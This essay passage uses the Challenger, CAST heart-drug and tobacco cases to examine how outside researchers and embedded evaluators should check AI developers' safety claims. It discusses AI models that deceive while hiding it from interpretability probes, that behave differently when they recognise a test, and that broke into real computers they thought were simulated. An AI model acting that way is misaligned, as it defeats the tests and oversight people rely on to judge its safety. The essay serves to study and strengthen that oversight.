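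The managers had little evidence for their figure. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed flight "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it ought to be.

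The shuttle's flight record could not show who was right either. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 flights before Challenger's last one. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers said, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers said, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were therefore nearly as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

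The condition of the returning boosters was more informative. On several flights, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings or leaked past them. On one earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring would fail only if the damage reached the full radius, so NASA officials concluded that there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack.

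### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years studying why NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite damage to its O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the "normalization of deviance". When engineers found damage to an O-ring, they officially recorded it as a possible danger, studied it, found a reason to think it was tolerable and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. When they found slightly worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none.

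No single step in this process has to look reckless. If reviewers accept 20% more damage each time, the limit will almost triple after six reviews. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to protect the seals. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work.

Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. At first, NASA let a part fly for at most half the time that two test samples had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Its staff justified this by no longer counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

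Vaughan was arguing against the usual explanation, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly overrode their engineers. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises this as "amoral calculation". The main evidence for it is a telephone conference the night before the launch, when the forecast was −5.5°C, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA officials objected. One of Thiokol's managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then withdrew the recommendation.

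One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned the company in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected in 1999 that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He thought managers made the decision because they could overrule people who understood the danger. Other researchers blamed "groupthink". According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, they pointed out that the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm and that NASA had never lost anyone in flight, which made its staff overconfident.

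Vaughan's account is the best explanation of the years before the launch. NASA had nothing to gain from losing a shuttle, and engineers had approved the earlier flights too. Her account explains the night before the launch less well. The Thiokol engineers couldn't prove that cold would make the seals fail, but the managers should have asked for proof that the launch was safe. Some managers heard a clear warning and went ahead anyway, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

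Feynman left open whether NASA's managers sincerely believed their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of shuttle failure. He thought they might have wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or they might have "sincerely believed it". Either way, he wrote, they had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

### The heart drugs

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with frequent extra beats die at about four times the rate of those without them. In the 1980s two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, were very good at suppressing these beats. Many doctors prescribed them because they thought fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths.

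The US government's heart institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats saved lives. The researchers were so confident the drugs worked that they planned a one-sided statistical test, which was not designed to detect whether the drugs increased deaths. The independent board monitoring the results insisted on stronger evidence before anyone declared the drugs a success. It also added a warning threshold for harm, though its members did not expect to need it.

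Every patient began by trying one or more of the drugs. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly gave them either the drug that had worked or a placebo. By the measure that doctors trusted, the treatment had therefore succeeded in everyone who received it. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months:

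| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats, and cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were two and a half times as likely to die. For every 22 people who took them, there was about one extra death.

The board had seen signs of this in September 1988, when there were 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. Its members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and they decided it was too early to act. This was reasonable, because late reports changed the count to 10 and 22. They stopped both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after the first patients enrolled. The trial of a third drug, moricizine, continued until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients died on moricizine and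 3 on placebo.

### Warnings that nobody used

Doctors could have learned of the danger earlier. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* notes that a 1983 review of the existing trials found no evidence that drugs of this kind reduced deaths.

In an article for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical testing, the cardiologist John Hampton admitted to missing a more direct warning. In 1980 his team tested a similar drug, lorcainide, on heart attack patients. It suppressed dangerous rhythms, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Hampton wrote that this "did not worry us particularly". The trial was about heart rhythms, and the team was following a rule of good research that you shouldn't read much into differences you hadn't planned to study. Several journals rejected the paper,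 and the team forgot about it until 1993. Anyone who reviewed the published trials in the meantime would have missed the nine deaths, even though nobody was hiding them.

The total number of deaths is disputed. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands a year in the United States at the peak. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found no sign of these deaths in national statistics. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no bump when flecainide and encainide were most popular. They concluded that the two drugs could not have added even 6,000 deaths a year. This is good evidence against the largest estimates for the new drugs. But they also found that total sales of the wider family of drugs did not rise when the new ones arrived.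 If the new drugs replaced older ones that were just as deadly, the switch would not have caused a bump.

Money also affected what doctors believed. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. Before the drugs went on sale, drug companies and regulators held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could just count extra heartbeats. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist who received industry support, led the expert panel, which decided that counting extra heartbeats was enough, despite considerable disagreement. The companies then paid for research by cardiologists who favoured the drugs and hired sympathetic researchers to teach other doctors.

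Leefmann calls this "manufactured certainty", whereas the tobacco industry had manufactured doubt. The cardiologists didn't have to lie for it to work. If half of the experts honestly like a drug and a company pays only that half to give lectures, audiences will hear only sincere praise.

### When can researchers trust an intermediate measure?

Medical researchers call a measure such as extra heartbeats a surrogate when they use it in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Fleming and DeMets explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate works only if a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. It isn't enough for the surrogate itself to predict the outcome. Grey hair, for example, predicts death quite well, but dyeing it doesn't extend life.

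The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces an earlier description of four ways a surrogate can fail. Each may have a counterpart in interpretability. For example, a developer might find a feature that seems to represent deception and train the model until the feature stops firing.

| How the measure fails | In a heart patient | In an AI model |
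|---|---|---|
| It plays no part in causing the harm | Extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart | The feature fires when the model reads about deception, not when it deceives |
| The treatment blocks only one route to the harm | The patient has fewer extra beats but dies of another heart attack | The model deceives people using other neurons |
| The treatment works in a way that the measure misses | A drug saves lives without reducing extra beats | Training makes the model more honest, but the feature fires as often as before |
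| The treatment does harm of its own | The drug sets off a fatal rhythm | Training teaches the model to hide what it is doing |

Hampton thought the drugs probably killed people by causing irregular heart rhythms, like the one in the last row, but the CAST researchers could not establish the mechanism.

Patients who had many extra beats really were in more danger, so CAST didn't show that the beats were useless as a warning. A feature that reliably appears when models deceive people would also be a useful warning. But it would be a mistake to assume that a model is safe because the feature has stopped appearing, especially if the developer made it stop. Amodei's advice to keep interpretability separate from training would help prevent this. Developers have already made a similar mistake with "unlearning". Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods appeared to hide a model's hazardous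 knowledge without removing it.

The comparison with medicine understates how quickly AI researchers can find out whether their measure is part of the cause, because they can copy a model, change one feature and rerun it thousands of times. But it also understates how hard it is to measure the harm they want to prevent. The CAST researchers could count deaths, whereas nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is a catastrophe. If AI researchers count bad behaviour in tests instead, a model that recognises the tests may behave well only while it is being tested.

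Developers could still run a trial like CAST on smaller harms, where no one would die. They could plant hidden flaws in 200 small models, pick half at random, and suppress suspicious features in those until their internals looked clean. A separate team, not told which models had been treated, would then count how often each one misbehaved. If the treated models misbehaved as much as the others, clean internals would be poor evidence of safety. If they misbehaved more, suppressing the features would have made the models less safe, much as the drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

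A bad result would not discredit interpretability in general. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have often applied CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

### What would have exposed the errors sooner?

| | What exposed the error | How long it took | What might have worked sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Medical research showed that the companies were wrong; a leak and lawsuits showed that they knew | 10 years for the Surgeon General's report, 40 for the leak | A legal power to demand the companies' research, and protection for staff who revealed it |
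| Challenger | A disaster | About four years after the first O-ring damage, in 1981 | Independent engineers who could stop a launch |
| Heart drugs | A randomised trial | About three years after flecainide went on sale, and nine after Hampton's trial | Trials that counted deaths before approval, and publication of every trial |

The two mostly sincere errors came to light faster, but sincerity was not the only reason. Nobody could overlook the shuttle explosion. The heart drugs could have kept killing people for decades, because deaths after a heart attack surprise no one. A doctor could prescribe the drugs, see the extra beats disappear, lose several patients and blame the disease each time. Only a comparison with similar patients not taking the drugs could reveal the problem.

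A check that works on a liar may be useless against an honest mistake. Investigators who seized the tobacco companies' files in 1960 would have found people admitting in private what the industry denied in public. In the cardiologists' files in 1985, they would mostly have found people who believed what they said in their lectures. At NASA, the managers may have been sincere, but the files would still have helped because the engineers disagreed with them. An outsider could have discovered this just by asking both groups how often a shuttle would crash, because their answers differed by a factor of a thousand.

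NASA already had a better check in place for the shuttle's software. The testers were independent of the programmers and took what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" towards them. They treated every error as serious, even if it was caught before a flight, and had found only about six in the programme's history. Managers suggested cutting back the tests because the software had such a good record. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part could cause errors in another. If a similar group had inspected the boosters and judged each damaged O-ring against the original design, NASA would have had to fix the joint or openly overrule its own inspectors.

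By 1964 there was enough evidence that smoking killed people to justify a government ban on cigarette advertising or a warning on every packet, whatever the executives believed. Proof from the documents that the companies were lying mattered more for punishing them and for deciding whether to trust what they said next.

Sincerity did help once the harm was known. The tobacco companies fought the evidence for decades, whereas the CAST researchers published their result within four months. Anderson and colleagues found that sales of encainide, flecainide and their closest relatives fell by 75%. But sales of the wider family of drugs fell by only 12% in the following year. Many doctors apparently stopped prescribing the drugs that had failed the trial but kept prescribing similar ones that nobody had tested in the same way.

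## What do outside researchers owe a developer that means what it says?

John Hampton's team had a duty to tell other doctors about the deaths in its heart drug trial, whether or not the makers of such drugs believed they were safe. Researchers who study AI have similar duties to the public. A developer's sincerity doesn't change those duties, but it might add some towards the developer itself. No established theory covers what outsiders owe a sincere company, so we have to reason from duties that people already accept.

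### Duties that do not depend on what the developer believes

A professor who builds an experiment on a developer's claim, or repeats it to students, lends it some of her authority, so she should test the claim or say that she hasn't. She could object that nobody appointed her to check a trillion-dollar company's work, and a chemist who never mentions AI plainly has no such duty. The duty to check falls on the field as a whole, and on individuals mainly when they ask others to rely on the claim.

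Researchers should also publish negative results. Suppose 20 teams each test a useless interpretability tool that has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one team sees it pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only teams with good news publish, readers will probably hear of a success and none of the failures. A short note on what the team tried would be enough, since writing up a failure takes time and sometimes shows only that the team was clumsy. Researchers have a better reason to hold back when a failure would be useful to criminals. Someone who finds a way past a biological weapons filter should tell the developer first and publish the details after the developer has fixed the filter.

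Funding matters because sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor, even when the researchers are honest. Researchers should disclose any money from a developer, free or early access to its models, and applications for jobs there. Some readers will use the disclosure as an excuse to ignore good work, but they would have more reason to dismiss it if they discovered the funding later.

### What sincerity might add

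Philosophers recommend a principle of charity, which means interpreting a speaker's words in the most sensible way they allow. This suits a sincere developer because it was trying to say something true. It suits a cynical developer less well, because that developer may have chosen its words because they sound like a stronger commitment than they are. Even a careful critic can misread a developer, as Neel Nanda did when he took Amodei's essay to claim more than it did.

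A charitable reading can also lead people to accept a claim they should reject. If Anthropic's methods found most of the flaws its own staff had planted, a charitable reader might say the company had met its goal of detecting "most model problems". A critic can avoid this by asking the company what it meant by that phrase, then holding it to the answer.

Outside researchers also have some duty to criticise a sincere developer's argument rather than its motives. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) does this. Anthropic had reported that in 43% of its automated test transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema credits Anthropic for measuring this but objects that it hardly estimated how much, or in which direction,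 the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction matters because if a suspicious model behaves better, the tests make it look safer than it is. But it might behave worse, as models did when they broke into real computers that they thought were simulated. This criticism can be right even if everyone at Anthropic is honest, and the company could answer it by publishing estimates of the effect.

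Motives are relevant when outsiders can't see the evidence. If Anthropic keeps its data secret and asks outsiders to trust its judgement, they can fairly point out how much money depends on that judgement. This is a reason to discount what Anthropic says, but accusing it of lying requires separate evidence.

Sincerity also affects how to report a mistake. Anyone who finds that a model is dangerous has to warn the people at risk, whether or not the developer is sincere. A sincere developer will probably want to fix the problem, so telling it privately first may be the quickest way to protect those people. A cynical developer might use the advance notice to hide the evidence, which is a reason to go to a regulator instead.

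Some researchers will reasonably resent doing free quality control for a rich company, particularly if a private correction leaves it with a cleaner record than it deserves. METR found a good way to let Anthropic fix its mistakes while keeping them on record. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assessed the text as it expected Anthropic to correct it. It also reviewed the uncorrected report, and listed in an appendix the criticisms that the corrections would remove.

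### Does anyone have to answer the call?

Amodei asked academics to take up interpretability, and in the same paragraph advertised jobs on Anthropic's team. A request doesn't oblige anyone to help merely because it is sincere, just as a charity's sincere appeal doesn't oblige everyone who reads it to donate. If academics have a duty to help, it comes from the importance of the problem.

That could be a powerful reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and one more researcher would reduce that chance by a millionth of its size. On average, the researcher would save 800 lives, which is more than most people could hope to save in any career. But the millionth is a guess. If the true figure is a hundred-millionth, the researcher would save eight lives on average, and might do far more good by working on pandemics.

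An academic has a duty to use her abilities for something worthwhile, and should take the call to study interpretability seriously if her skills fit, but she may decide that something else matters more or suits her better. Someone might object that people aren't free to pick their favourite cause when everyone's life is at stake, just as a strong swimmer who sees a child drowning can't walk on because he prefers to give to the blind. But the swimmer knows what to do, knows it will probably work and can see that nobody else is there. The academic doesn't know what to do or whether it will work, and well-funded companies are already hiring people to study interpretability.

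Outside researchers may also help the public more by checking Anthropic's work than by adding to it. Anthropic can hire clever people, and increasingly it can use AI. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological weapons filters, then compared their work with that of an automated system. According to Anthropic, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where the humans had weeks or months. But the public still has to trust Anthropic's account of what its system found. An academic who repeats an interpretability experiment and reports that it failed provides an independent check, which Anthropic can't get by hiring her.

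Academics may also dislike that their work will improve one company's products, as Amodei openly hopes interpretability will. This isn't a strong reason to refuse, since medical researchers often help drug companies make money and few people think they should stop. If academics publish their methods, Anthropic's competitors can use them too. A researcher has more reason to object if the work depends on secret access and only Anthropic can use the result. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, so some apparently independent researchers in the field may need to disclose a connection.

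### Could helping make a researcher complicit?

Suppose Maya, a neuroscientist, publishes a tool that finds 95% of the deceptive tendencies that researchers plant in models. A developer scans a new model with it, finds nothing, and cites the result as a reason to release the model. The model turns out to be deceptive, and people get hurt.

The scan is less reassuring if the tool is worse at detecting deception that nobody planted. Suppose the model had a 10% chance of being deceptive before the scan, and the tool never gives false alarms. If the tool catches 95% of deceptive models, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only half of the models that became deceptive on their own, the chance is still 5.3%.

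If Maya warned that she had tested the tool only on planted deception, and the developer left out her warning, she isn't complicit in the release. But once she knows the developer is misusing her result, she should say so publicly. If she keeps quiet because she hopes to work there, she becomes partly responsible. She would be even more responsible if she had signed the developer's safety case without knowing whether her tool could support it.

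Maya can't excuse her work by saying that someone else would have built a similar tool, because that excuse is no better for academics than for developers. She has a more convincing defence if she expected the tool to prevent more harm than it caused. Whether it does depends on how developers use it. A sincere developer is more likely to report the tool's limits and act on a bad result, but it may also be more willing to treat a clean scan as permission to build something more powerful. Maya could reduce this danger by making her help conditional. For example, she could require the developer to publish the tool's error rates whenever it cites a scan, and to accept in writing that she may criticise how it uses the results.

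### What sincerity does not earn

The best argument for deferring to Anthropic's staff is that they have seen models that outsiders haven't. That is a reason to believe them about facts they can look up, but having run a test doesn't make people better at judging whether the test was good.

Outsiders can only know that Anthropic is more careful than other developers if people report its failures as readily as its successes. If its friends keep quiet about the failures, its good reputation will stop being evidence that it is careful. Some people who fear AI will still feel a strong pull to stay silent, particularly if they have friends at Anthropic. They may worry that, if Anthropic is the most careful developer, criticising it might send customers and staff to companies that care less. Critics can avoid helping those companies by applying the same tests to them and publishing the comparison.

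A sincere developer may also feel that people should accept weaker evidence from it, since nobody can prove that a model is safe. But how sure we need to be depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe model, D the cost of delaying a safe one, and p the probability that the model is safe. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the expected benefit, pD, is greater than the expected harm, (1 − p)H, which means that

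p > H / (H + D)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the delay, releasing the model is justified only if it is more than 99% likely to be safe. The developer's sincerity might justify a slightly higher estimate of that probability, but it doesn't change the threshold.

### Sixteen employees

METR's review shows that even an honest company can fall short of such a standard. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy to reveal much, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

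Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that five had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model, and counted them with the rest. One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer. Anthropic didn't follow up in this way with people whose first answers were reassuring, so the process could only make the model look weaker.

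The answers were also less informative than they seemed, because the most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in a number. It also objected to the wording of one table, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". And it pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, for example if humans still chose the direction and AI did everything else.

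METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from public use before releasing the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

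There was a lot that METR couldn't see or didn't check. It received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. It lacked the expertise to assess whether AI research would be automated before fields such as weapons research, as Anthropic assumed. It didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence secret. Its verdict didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, about two months after starting work and far too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6.

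Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR was free throughout to say that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. But Anthropic still had this veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the next report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

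Even that much access can reveal something the public version leaves out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement may well have been sincere, but "about two" would have been more informative.

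### Evaluators with desks

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. He said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whether or not its competitors did.

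*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and a contract letting them publish without its editorial control. It also quotes Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is the best argument for embedded evaluators, and it applies fully to a sincere company, because an employee deciding where a report stops may honestly choose a point that suits the company.

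The terms discussed in the negotiations were less generous than the essay's. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions.

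Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what is under them. Other evaluators get less:

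| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts |
| Third, currently METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

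Customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (the design of their networks) remain off limits even to METR. Withholding the architecture makes it harder to check how well interpretability works on Claude. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the question really requires them.

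OpenAI made a similar pledge in September and signed up four evaluators in November, including METR. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but that is much less useful to the public than what the employee said.

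### Pay, friends and the right to stay

Karpf expected the pay gap to draw evaluators into jobs at Anthropic. Otherwise, he thought, they would be "utterly outmatched" by the people they were checking. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Enron paid Andersen to audit it, so the comparison doesn't fit METR very well. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. The comparison fits Accenture much better, because Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*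 (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

METR's funding doesn't solve the problem of evaluators who want a job at Anthropic. After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officers had worked on its audit for that firm in the past year. AI evaluators could similarly agree not to join a company for a year or two after inspecting it. They would probably want better pay in return, and the money would have to come from someone other than that company.

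In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR's finances are less independent than they look. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits being unable to prove it. That funding would worry an auditor, but the free use of models worries me less, since METR can't test a model without using it.

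The social ties are harder to dismiss. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

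METR could reply that AI safety is a young field, and most people who can judge a frontier model learned how at the same few companies and charities. Evaluators with no connections might miss more than evaluators with too many. Employees may also tell a friend something they wouldn't tell an inspector. But it is hard to write that your friends are endangering the public, and an evaluator can soften a sentence without noticing. METR could publish a register of its evaluators' personal ties and keep anyone with close ties off the team. Anthropic could also have evaluators from different backgrounds examine the same question and report separately. For example, Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do, while METR doesn't take Anthropic's money.

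Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can check a company with thousands. But a small team can do quite well if it chooses what to inspect. Suppose METR examines a random 5% of Anthropic's training runs. If a bad practice affects 60 runs, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it affects only one run, the chance is 5%. Six evaluators could therefore discover a repeated bad practice, but they would probably miss a single disastrous decision unless somebody told them about it.

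The most serious criticism is that Anthropic can expel METR. Gyges thinks METR's staff will know this and behave accordingly. But expelling them would embarrass Anthropic, and METR did call Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, when the company could have blocked the review. That is a good sign, but it did Anthropic little harm because METR agreed with the company's conclusion. Nobody knows what would happen if METR announced that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release. Only a law could give evaluators a right to stay. Amodei included embedded evaluators in the legislation he proposed in November, and Anthropic has promised a more detailed proposal on their funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026.

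Gyges also suspects that the plan is an attempt to sabotage oversight. There is little evidence for this, and the other criticisms don't depend on it. Six people with revocable access would be a weak substitute for a regulator even if Amodei proposed them in good faith, as he probably did.

### What the developer owes in return

A developer that sincerely asks for help should make it possible to help. It would be unreasonable to ask academics to spend years on a problem while withholding what they need to tell whether they are making progress. Cynical developers owe the public much of this too, but a sincere one should be willing to provide it before the law requires it, because it wants to know if it is wrong.

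A developer should give access to people it wouldn't have chosen. Anthropic could let a university or a government body award some places to qualified critics, including researchers who want to test interpretability methods on Claude's internals. More visitors would increase the risk of leaks, so the company could reasonably make them sign confidentiality agreements and work on its premises. It should not be able to reject critics because they expect a bad result.

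The developer should also publish data that lets others check its conclusions. For the survey, this would have meant publishing all 16 original answers alongside the revised ones. For test awareness, it would mean showing how the same model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, as cheema requested. Some data would help attackers or competitors, so the developer could give that to evaluators instead.

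People who test models without an invitation need legal protection. A researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose her account or face a lawsuit. Bounty programmes give permission, but only to look for faults the company has asked about. A developer could promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests its models in good faith, harms nobody, avoids other people's data and reports dangerous findings privately first. Criminals might pretend to be researchers, but the promise would give them little protection under these conditions, since they want to use the faults they find rather than report them.

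Finally, a developer should say in advance what would prove it wrong. Anthropic could have an outside team plant flaws in models, and announce how many its interpretability methods must find by a certain date. The test would need many flaws, because methods that miss one flaw in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding 20 out of 20. Anthropic's methods would have to find about 300 in a row before we could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

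If Anthropic set the standard beforehand, it would be harder for the company to reinterpret a disappointing result, as it did when it went back to the five employees. Anthropic should also say what it will do if the methods fail. It already keeps a public log of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it explained why it had moved one deadline from May to September. It could add an interpretability target and commit to a consequence for missing it. For example, if its methods miss more than a fifth of the planted flaws at the end of 2027, Anthropic would stop citing clean scans as evidence that a model is safe, and would hold back any model whose safety case depended on them.
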